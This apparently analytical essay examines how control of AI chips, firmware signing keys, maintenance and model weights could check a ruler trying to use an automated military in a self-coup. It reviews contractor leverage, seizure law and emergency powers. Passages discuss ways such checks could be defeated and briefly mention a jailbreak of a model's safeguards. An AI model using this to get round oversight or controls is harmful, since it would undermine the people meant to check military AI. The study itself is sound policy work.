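| Nvidia, August 2025 | Part of the revenue from certain sales to China | Shares or votes | Export licences |
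| Nvidia, November 2026 | Nothing | A right to choose the chief executive | Its assurance about security and Trump's public pressure |

These events don't show that either company would help with a coup. Neither had refused to supply chips, and the government wasn't asking for anything to use against Americans. An executive who will trade shares for grants might still refuse to arm a dictator. But both chief executives now have reason to think that the president can help them keep their jobs or lose them, which makes it harder for them to act independently of him.

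Both decisions were also discouragingly fast. Intel's board approved the deal 15 days after Trump turned on Tan, and Nvidia's reversed itself in six. A chipmaker that refused to renew the example's 30-day licences would have stopped 2,000 of the 10,000 processors if it gave in after six days, and 5,000 if it gave in after 15. In either case the ruler would then get them all back. Withholding only new supplies for 15 days would have deprived him of 82 chips.

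The chipmaker should therefore not be the issuer. The court-supervised body that approves the weapons software could issue the licences instead. In Petrie's design the issuer's public key is built into the chip's circuitry, so a manufacturer that gave in to the ruler could not sign licences for chips it had already sold. The ruler could still demand new chips without the switch, but he could not use them until the manufacturer had produced them and the army had installed them.

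## Maintenance: contractors' hold on the F-35 and the Afghan air force

Mechanics have to install new chips, and many of the mechanics who maintain military aircraft work for contractors. The contractors often hold the spare parts and repair manuals too, so in principle they could ground a force's aircraft by withdrawing. The American military relies on Lockheed Martin and its suppliers to maintain the F-35 fighter, and has spent more than a decade trying to rely on them less. The Afghan air force lost its contractors in the middle of 2021, and the Afghan government fell that August.

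### What Lockheed Martin and its suppliers control

When the Pentagon started the F-35 programme in the late 1990s, it chose not to buy the aircraft's technical data, such as drawings and instructions for making and repairing parts. It hoped to save money and make the contractors answerable for keeping the aircraft in service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has been reporting on the consequences since 2014. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that contractors led seven of the twelve areas of upkeep, including spare parts, repair planning and ground equipment.

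Military mechanics on the bases could not do some simple repairs that they had always done on older fighters, because Lockheed Martin or the maker of the part controlled the instructions. Requests for guidance could take 60 days to answer. When one deployed unit had trouble with its ejection seats, the manufacturer's representative had to come out to the ship by helicopter. Ordering parts was also difficult, because the part numbers were in a Lockheed Martin database that the mechanics could not open. Of the 14 bases that answered a question about this, three said they always had to ask a contractor for the number.

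The contractors also wrote and still maintain the aircraft's software, which has more than eight million lines of code. The military has programmers who maintain software for other aircraft, but it never acquired the F-35's source code, the version that a programmer can read and change. It therefore needs the contractors to write an update before anyone can sign it.

The military's depots, which do the heaviest repairs, could work on 44 of 68 planned groups of components by April 2023. The Pentagon expected them to cover all 68 by 2027. The depots took less than half as long as the manufacturers to make repairs, but the manufacturers still repaired 73% of components, and officials thought the depots would handle only about 65% when fully equipped. The depots also worked rather like Lockheed Martin's subcontractors. The government provided the buildings and workers, while the company provided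 management, guidance and spare parts.

A ruler planning a coup would not feel bound by intellectual property, so contractors would keep only some of this control. Mechanics at one base told GAO that they had the skills to fix much of their broken ground equipment but could not, because most of it was proprietary. If the obstacle is only legal, an order from the president might remove it, but mechanics still could not follow instructions they had never seen.

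| What the contractors hold | What happens if they refuse and the ruler ignores their rights |
|---|---|
| Licences limiting the use of data that the military already has | Military mechanics use the data anyway |
| Part numbers and up-to-date instructions | Mechanics work slowly from old copies, unless someone copies the database |
| Source code | The aircraft keep their present software, with its faults |
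| Repairs at the manufacturers' plants | Broken components pile up until the state takes over the plants or expands its depots |
| Spare parts at sites that contractors run | Troops can collect the parts, if they know where to look |

The parts might be hard to find. The Pentagon owns about 26 million F-35 parts, worth some $31 billion, at more than 700 sites around the world. GAO's *F-35 Program* reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon's records of them were outdated, inaccurate and incomplete. So even the Pentagon could not accurately estimate *S*, the time the fleet could run on what it already has.

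### Falling readiness

Even with the contractors' cooperation, most American F-35s cannot fly a mission at any given time. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports both the share of time that aircraft can perform at least one of their missions and the share that they can perform all of them.

| | 2021 | 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American F-35s | About 450 | More than 800 | |
| Able to perform at least one mission | 67% | 44% | 80% |
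| Able to perform every mission | 38% | 25% | 65% |

The contractors are only partly to blame for this. The armed services spent too little on spare parts and depots for years because they preferred to buy new aircraft. Corrosion was also a problem, and some new jets arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late. Still, the officials who run the programme told GAO that the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations". Between 2020 and 2023 they paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million in bonuses meant to improve readiness and supply, but these measures mostly stagnated or got worse.

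The share of aircraft that were ready fell, but the fleet grew, so the number ready rose from about 300 in 2021 (67% of 450) to about 350 in 2025 (44% of 800). Both numbers are rough, since the rates leave out aircraft that are away at the depots. A readiness rate that alarms an air force preparing to fight China might therefore not trouble a ruler who needed only a few dozen aircraft and could choose the ones that worked.

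### Trying to buy the data

In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data it owned, which it needed and what the rest would cost. The Pentagon agreed and published a strategy in July 2025. By then it was also buying an illustrated list of the aircraft's parts. A new plan to improve readiness will cost about $13.7 billion more than the services had intended to spend by 2031, but GAO found that the plan does not solve the problem of access to data.

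Price and distrust among the suppliers are two reasons for the delay. One major subcontractor held back its data partly because it feared that Lockheed Martin would get them. The data also go out of date, so the programme pays for access to the contractors' own systems, which hold the current versions. The contractors could presumably cut off this access, much as an AI developer could cut off access to a model on its servers.

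Like the F-35, other weapons depend on contractors for maintenance. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five weapons, including a submarine and an armoured vehicle, and found that each depended on a single supplier for some of its maintenance. On one warship, a repair company would not replace a crane motor unless the manufacturer was present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

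The law is part of the problem. It gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation and maintenance, except "detailed manufacturing or process data", which some repairs require. GAO has asked Congress to clarify the Pentagon's rights to data that fall into both categories.

The Pentagon can buy the technical data it needs to end its dependence on a contractor if it has something to bargain with. It got a full package of technical data for the F/A-18 fighter as part of the deal for the last batch of aircraft. However, the manufacturer of the F/A-18's radio-frequency cables has declined for more than a decade to sell the rights to them, so mechanics take cables from grounded jets. This is one of the longest refusals by any supplier, but the F/A-18 fleet has kept flying throughout.

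### The right to repair in Congress

Legislators have tried to give the military the repair rights it failed to buy. In 2025 the House and the Senate each put a right-to-repair measure into their drafts of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, led the effort in the Senate, and the Trump administration supported it. Defence companies lobbied against it, and in December the negotiators left both measures out of the final bill.

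The idea returned in the bill for 2027. On 4 June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a version with an amendment by Representative Pat Harrigan that would give the Pentagon access to critical technical data to repair equipment without relying on contractor monopolies. "We got right to repair done," Harrigan said the next day, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). His claim was premature, since a measure had reached the same stage the year before and failed. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported that the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote in July that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

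Operation and maintenance can make up 70% of a weapon's total cost, according to POGO's *The Right to Repair for the United States Military*, and some contractors bid low for the original sale because they expect to earn the money back on upkeep. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic 2026) describes an industry afraid of losing revenue and control of its intellectual property. The fear about intellectual property is reasonable, because companies will fund less of their own research if the Pentagon can give the results to a competitor.

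Both sides argue about money and readiness, but a right to repair would also weaken the contractors' veto. With the data, the military could do more repairs itself or hire another firm, so *R*, the time needed to replace a holder, would fall. Reformers in both parties would do this for a ruler, as the Air Force did when it made CCA software interchangeable, so he would not have to do anything suspicious.

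Opposing the right to repair in order to keep this protection against a coup would be a mistake. The dependence on contractors costs money every year and could lead to deaths in a war. The protection is also accidental, since Lockheed Martin never agreed to provide it.

### When the Afghan air force lost its contractors

Lockheed Martin's refusal is hypothetical, but in Afghanistan the contractors did leave. According to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the watchdog for American spending there, contractors in early 2021 did all the maintenance on the Afghan air force's Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transport planes, and much of it on its light combat aircraft. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their older, Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, but the United States had been replacing those with Black Hawks.

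The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban required the contractors to leave along with the troops. The American command advising the Afghan air force warned that without contractors, none of the force's aircraft types would remain effective in combat for more than a few months. Nobody expected the air force to sustain itself before 2030.

So *S* was a few months and *R* was about nine years. The Afghan government also had no way to compel the contractors, who worked for foreign companies under American contracts. After leaving, some contractors tried to coach Afghan mechanics by video call, which was a poor substitute for working alongside them.

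Readiness fell almost as soon as the contractors left. SIGAR reported that 77% of the Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and May 2021, but only 39% in June. The share for one type of light attack plane fell from 93% to 63%. Heavy use also contributed to the decline. The Taliban were advancing and American air support had mostly gone, so Afghan crews were flying every type of aircraft at least 25% beyond its recommended maintenance intervals.

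Kabul fell on 15 August, about six weeks after American troops left Bagram, their main air base. SIGAR's 2022 assessment of the collapse named the decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important cause, but this combines several losses:

- American air strikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, well before the contractors left.
- Afghan soldiers took the withdrawal as a sign that the United States had abandoned them, and many surrendered without a fight.
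- President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists.
- The Taliban murdered pilots in their homes and on the streets.

The shortage of working aircraft made some of this worse, because outposts that depended on helicopters for food, ammunition and evacuating the wounded had more reason to give up. But the government would probably have fallen even if the mechanics had kept working, though perhaps some months later.

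The Afghan air force was also still flying as Kabul fell, and its crews escaped to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan in dozens of military aircraft. The contractors' departure had worn the fleet down over weeks. The crews then took much of the remaining fleet out of the war in a day or two, and an automated force would have no crews to do this.

### How fast a refusal would work

The Black Hawks' readiness halved in about a month. That rate is plausible for a force that is flying hard with few spares, though one bad month in a losing war is limited evidence. The table applies it to 1,000 working drones and compares it with a slower rate, at which half of the remaining drones fail every three months.

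| Time since the maintainers left | Working, if half fail each month | Working, if half fail every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 933 | 977 |
| 1 week | 851 | 948 |
| 30 days | 500 | 794 |
| 90 days | 125 | 500 |
| 180 days | 16 | 250 |

A coup that takes three days would hardly be affected. If the ruler needs only 60 drones, he would still have enough for four months in the first case and a year in the second. He could extend either period by taking parts from broken drones, as F/A-18 mechanics do.

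Holding a country takes many more machines than seizing its capital. If the ruler needs 500 drones to patrol the cities and guard the ports, he will run short after one month in the first case and three in the second. He would also have to fly them every day, which wears them out faster. Refusing maintenance can therefore threaten a lasting occupation, if the refusal also lasts for months. The Afghan contractors were out of their former customer's reach, but the ruler could reach a domestic contractor's mechanics because they live in the country he has just taken over.

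Drones may also need less maintenance than the aircraft in these two cases. A crewed fighter wears out in peacetime because its pilot has to practise. The Air Force expects its CCAs to fly much less often, since software doesn't need practice to keep its skills. A ruler could therefore start with a fleet that has spent most of its life in storage and is nearly new, with its spare parts unused.

Cheap expendable drones need even less maintenance. The small attack drones common in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars and fly once, so nobody repairs them. A ruler with 50,000 in a warehouse could use 500 a day for 100 days with little more upkeep than charging and checking the batteries. After that he would need more from the factory, and the makers of drones and chips would have the veto instead of the mechanics. These drones can kill people, but they can't stand at a checkpoint or search a house,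 so an occupation would still need machines that last.

Robots might eventually do the repairs as well. The state would then need the repair data and a stock of parts, but not the consent of thousands of mechanics. If the maintenance contractor kept the robots' software on its own servers, it could still stop repairs, and do so faster than by withdrawing people. If the state had its own copy of the software, maintenance would no longer be a separate part of the force, except for the supply of new parts. A right to repair that covers data in a form robots can use would bring this closer.

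While people still do the maintenance, mechanics may be more useful for reporting tampering than for stopping a military by refusing to work. They open the machines regularly, so they could notice that someone has replaced a weapons chip or fitted an unapproved radio. The law could require an outside mechanic to inspect every armed drone each month and report any change directly to the court-supervised body that approves the weapons software. The military could still keep all of its repair data and do the repairs itself. The inspections would have to happen before a coup, though, and a ruler who postponed them for a month would need a convincing reason for the delay.

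## Seizure and emergency powers: from the steel mills to AI companies

If a contractor refuses to cooperate, the government can try to take it over. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in 1952. The Supreme Court made him give the mills back, but largely because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress has given the president quite a lot of power over companies, and they have much less protection when he uses it.

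### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. The union postponed a strike for about three months while a federal board looked for a settlement, then set it for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon they used contained steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running.

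Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to keep running them as "operating managers for the United States", and they obeyed under protest, according to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw). He therefore did not need government officials who could make steel. A government that seized an AI company or a chip factory could also rely on the existing staff, as long as enough of the managers and engineers kept working.

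Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress did nothing. The companies sued. On 30 April a district court ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to take the case and ruled against Truman on 2 June, by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither let him seize the mills. The government had not claimed that a statute authorized the seizure. It described the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", and relied on the president's inherent power to deal with an emergency.

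Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to get the workers back for 80 days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. That is longer than the 55 days he held the mills. But Congress had passed the act over his veto, and the union had already waited more than 80 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. In the Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), he sorted the president's actions into three groups:

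1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's authority "is at its maximum".
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where it may be uncertain who is in charge.
3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had already provided other ways to get supplies from unwilling companies. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that in 1947 the House had voted more than three to one against a general power to seize plants.

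Jackson's test suggests that a law giving an independent institution a signing key should state that the president may not seize the key or direct the institution, even in an emergency. If the law is silent, a seizure falls into what Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain.

It should cover brief seizures too. Frankfurter expressly left open what he would have thought of a seizure for "a short, explicitly temporary period" that ended unless Congress approved it. A brief seizure matters more here than it would at a steel mill, because a week is enough time to sign new software for every drone in the country.

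The ruling's effect also depended on Truman's willingness to obey it. He returned the mills immediately, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days. A president who was already breaking the law to stay in power might ignore a similar ruling.

### Seizures that Congress had allowed

Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that had let the executive seize factories, transport or communications. Congress attached limits to all of them. Some applied only in wartime, and one required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency.

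Under one of these laws, President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when war freight was piling up on its way to the ports. The Federal Control Act of 1918 then set the compensation and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The railway companies could hardly refuse, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's control.

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize plants where a labour dispute threatened the war effort. In 1944 Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused a federal board's order to extend a union contract. President Roosevelt ordered a seizure, and within two days soldiers had carried Avery out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned what it had seized, then took more of the company's property that December. A district judge ruled that the second seizure was illegal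 because the Act did not cover retailers. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and the government gave the property back before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

| Seizure | Did Congress authorise it? | How long the government kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Yes | 26 months |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | Yes, according to the appeals court | About ten months |
| Steel mills, 1952 | No | 55 days |

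Lawyers can also change their minds about which seizures are lawful. In June 1941, before the 1943 Act, Roosevelt sent troops to take over a strike-bound aircraft factory in California. Jackson, then his attorney general, defended the seizure. Eleven years later the government cited it in the steel case, and Jackson replied that it "cannot be regarded as even a precedent".

A ruler whose party controls Congress could ask for a new seizure law, which would put him in Jackson's first group, but he may not need one. A 1948 law still in force lets the president order supplies that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If the manufacturer refuses, the president may "take immediate possession" of its plant, according to the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*. The government must pay fair compensation, and an executive who wilfully refuses to give the order priority can go to prison for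 three years.

For an order of more than $25 million, the president must notify Congress and wait 60 days, during which either house can object. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, an objection by one house probably has no legal force. Smaller orders, such as one for almost 25,000 drone processors at $1,000 each, need no notice. A second law, listed in the U.S. Code under *Industrial mobilization*, allows similar seizures "in time of war or when war is imminent".

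These laws plainly cover chips and spare parts. It is less clear that they cover model weights or a firmware signature, since Congress wrote the 1948 law for "articles or materials" from a "plant, mine, or other facility". A data centre might count as a facility, but a court would have to decide whether the president could take its contents, and the army might have copied them before the court ruled.

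### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The president's broadest current powers over industry come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act originally let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. He can still use the act to force a company to work for the government without taking it over.

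Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the government require a company to fill government orders before any others. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, including for software. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let a president use it.

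| Part | What the government could demand | How the holder might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The existing model, without the restrictions in the contract | Argue that the restrictions are part of the product |
| Model weights, retrained | A version without the trained-in refusals | Argue that this is a new product, and that the order forces it to speak |
| Firmware | A signature on the military's own update | Argue that it does not offer to sign updates of this kind |
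| Chips | Priority over every other customer | It has little to argue if it already makes the chip |
| Maintenance | Spare parts and repairs before anyone else gets them | It has little to argue, but its mechanics can resign |

The mechanics can resign because the Act excludes contracts of employment. The president can order Lockheed Martin to repair a fleet but cannot use the Act to make a particular person do the work. AI researchers and firmware engineers can also resign, so a mass resignation might delay the ruler even if the company has given in. It would do little to protect a signing key, because one willing employee can use it.

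If a signer approves updates every month, the government can also argue that it wants the usual service for one more program. The signer's best reply is that its service is checking software against a rule, so signing a program that breaks the rule would be a different service. A statute that defined the signer's job this way would make the reply much stronger.

The Act's penalties and protections both encourage companies to obey. Wilfully disobeying an order can bring a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company like Nvidia, but the prison sentence may worry its executives. A company that obeys is protected from damages even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection is one of the few parts of the Act that never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

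### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act in February 2026, when Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth might have been making either of two demands.

The more likely demand was for Claude as it stood, without the usage policy. The government could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same. Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the sweeping wording of the allocation power "arguably tilts in the government's direction".

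The government could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", although the Commerce Department can override this. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It would have had a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in a court's powers, whereas the Defense Production Act is meant to compel companies.

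The Pentagon already feared that Anthropic might hide restrictions in its models. Forced retraining would give it more reason to fear this, because the engineers would be working under threat of prison.

No court ruled on Hegseth's threat. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped it and chosen the supply-chain risk designation instead, according to Lawfare. But a threat can pressure a company even if the government never issues an order. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

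If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest and asked a court to suspend it, which can take only days. This is reasonable for an AI developer, which can withdraw its model if it wins. Obeying first would be useless for a signer, because a court cannot undo the signature once the drones have accepted a program, and they may have carried out the ruler's orders before the court rules. The law should therefore let a signer wait for a judge's decision before signing, without risking a penalty.

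### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act needs regular renewal, which gives Congress a chance to limit it. But Congress tends to renew it inside a larger bill, and when that bill is a stopgap budget, few legislators will shut down the government over priority orders. The latest extension was in a stopgap budget that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension kept the Act in force until 11 December 2026.

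The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority status, but they can arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The seizure law of 1948 has no expiry date, so a ruler could still use it during a lapse.

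In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer-term bill. It would renew the Act until 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would stop a defense secretary from using such an order as a bargaining tool outside those emergencies. It would do little to restrain a president, because the president declares national emergencies.

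### Radio stations and export controls

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a national emergency. He can do the same to wire networks if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet the section covers.

A ruler who controls the communications networks can weaken divided control by preventing an institution that discovers a coup from telling people about it. He could also take over the transmitters that carry a remote off-switch's signal, though this would not defeat an expiring licence.

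On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But according to Masnick's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that had already checked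 could have complied without cutting off Americans.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the government had learned of it. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Four days later, more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to release the model, citing foreign competition and the need to fix weaknesses in networks (Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

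There is a reasonable case for a power like this, because if a model could help criminals break into hospitals, the government should not have to wait months for a judge. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An unexplained letter on a Friday evening does not meet that standard.

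The controls could not force Anthropic to hand anything over, so they would not by themselves give a ruler an army, but they could deprive his opponents of AI models. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the government can cut off journalists, state governments and Congress with one letter to the developer. A ruler could also use the ban on foreign employees to remove engineers from a company that signs firmware or maintains drones.

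Such an order is hard to challenge in court. If it rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the company cannot sue under the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies and has to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

### The case for nationalization

Some people want the state to own AI companies outright. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that "the oligarchs wielding a weapon of mass destruction should get nothing". He calls control of AI "a sovereignty question, and the people must win", and suggests that the Defense Production Act "can be the lever of victory".

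Ackerman's reasons are serious. Senior researchers say their own work might kill everyone, but they continue it. The public cannot see inside the companies, so it cannot tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to impress investors. A few unelected executives are making decisions that could destroy millions of jobs. Ackerman writes from the left, but his complaint overlaps with Joel Thayer's objection to private vetoes over the military. A state project might also protect the weights from theft better than a start-up does, and it could slow down without losing customers to a rival.

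The Act would not work as he hopes, because Congress removed its power to requisition property more than 70 years ago. Congress could pass a new law to nationalise the companies, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for any property it takes.

The greater problem is that the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. If he had used them to take over Anthropic in November 2026, the new owner would have been the same administration that had punished the company for its two restrictions. The public would have had control only through its power to elect the president, and a president attempting a self-coup is trying to escape the next election.

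A single state project would also remove most of the independent holders at once. It would have the weights and might sign its own software and design its own chips. If AI could also do the repairs, there would be no contractor left who could refuse to cooperate. Companies give in easily, as Intel and Nvidia did, but a ruler has to pressure them one at a time, and somebody may notice the pressure.

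### Public ownership with several owners

Nationalization need not put everything under the president. Congress could buy the companies and give the weights to one public body and the signing key to another, both outside the Defense Department. Control would then depend on who appoints the people in charge and who can dismiss them.

Suppose nine commissioners hold the key that unlocks a model for use inside the country. A ruler can count on every commissioner he chose himself, and has an independent 30% chance of winning over each of the others. The table shows his chance of getting enough votes.

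| Commissioners whom the ruler chose | If he needs five votes | If he needs seven votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.4% |
| Three | 58% | 7% |
| Five | 100% | 35% |

The numbers are invented, and real commissioners would influence one another. But in this example, a ruler who chooses only three of the nine is nearly six times as likely to get his five votes. Requiring seven votes would be much safer, but it would let any three commissioners block a lawful operation.

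The obvious way to minimize the ruler's choices is to have the legislature make the appointments. In Germany, each house of parliament chooses half the judges of the Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, so a governing party normally needs the opposition's agreement. A commission chosen the same way could hold the keys to an automated force. Its members could serve long terms that end in different years, so that no single election could replace a majority of them.

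This would be harder in the United States. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce the law. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that the president must be able to dismiss an agency's sole director. Congress can let courts appoint some lesser officials, which is another reason to prefer a body that judges supervise.

State governments could also hold keys. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. A state agency with a key would therefore have a constitutional argument, unavailable to companies, for refusing a federal order. That argument might fail, since the Defense Production Act's definition of a "person" includes state agencies and the president can already take command of a state's National Guard. Still, a ruler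 would find it harder to threaten the governors of several states than the board of one company, especially if the governors belonged to different parties.

A law that allowed seizures in a real war could also treat the parts differently, for example by letting the president take over a chip factory for a limited time, as Wilson took over the railways, but never the signing keys. The army can use a factory's chips against a foreign enemy without gaining any new power over citizens, but it needs the keys to change what the drones may do at home.

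### Emergencies and democratic decline

Many of these powers begin with a declared emergency. Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He gave the example of Germany, whose constitution after the First World War let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, and the last suspension, under Hitler, became permanent.

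Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested the connection more systematically in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline in years with a state of emergency than in years without one. This increase is relative, so if the chance of decline were 4% in a year without a state of emergency, it would be 7% in a year with one.

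The study cannot show that the emergencies caused the decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic collapses, which can damage a democracy even if the government claims no new powers. Some leaders may also declare an emergency because they already intend to weaken the courts, and statistical controls cannot fully separate that intention from the declaration.

Emergency powers may tempt honest leaders, or dishonest leaders may declare emergencies as a first step. Either way, the law for an automated force should make these powers hard to use against the holders. Jackson's rule was that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when somebody other than the executive controls them. Abolishing them would be a mistake, because a country under attack needs factories to fill military orders first.

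### How quickly courts and legislatures act

South Korea's parliament controls emergency powers as Jackson recommended, and it used that control in December 2024. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. Police and soldiers tried to close off the assembly building, and some legislators climbed over the fence. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in about three and a half hours later.

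Courts have been much slower.

| Event | Who acted | Time since the president or government acted |
|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea | Parliament votes to end it | 2½ hours |
| | President lifts it | 6 hours |
| Steel seizure | District court orders the mills returned, but an appeals court suspends the order | 22 days |
| | Supreme Court rules against Truman | 55 days |
| Ban on Anthropic | District court temporarily blocks the measures | 27 days |
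| | District court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 6 months |
| | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon in the other case | 7 months |

The Supreme Court decided the steel case quickly by its own standards, and courts can act within a day if they have to. A judge heard the steel companies on 9 April, the first full day of the seizure, but declined to intervene. Judges who have to decide in a few hours tend to leave things as they are. That helps a ruler who has already seized the mills, but not a ruler who still needs his drones unlocked.

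The Korean vote depended on conditions that an automated force would change. Martial law failed partly because soldiers were slow to carry out their orders and crowds outside the Assembly got in their way. South Korea's Constitutional Court credited both the soldiers and the crowds when it later removed Yoon from office. Drones at every entrance would have carried out their orders without delay. The motion needed 151 votes in the 300-member Assembly, so it would have fallen one short if 40 of the 190 legislators had failed to get inside.

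A parliament could make its veto less dependent on members reaching the parliament building. Each member could hold part of a signing key and use it from anywhere. Military machines inside the country would lock unless a majority of members signed again, perhaps every six hours, with an exception for repelling foreign attacks.

This would not work in a parliament whose majority supported the coup, and the United States would first have to change its law on emergencies. Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Those votes would have been enough to end the emergency under South Korea's rule, which requires only a majority of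 legislators.
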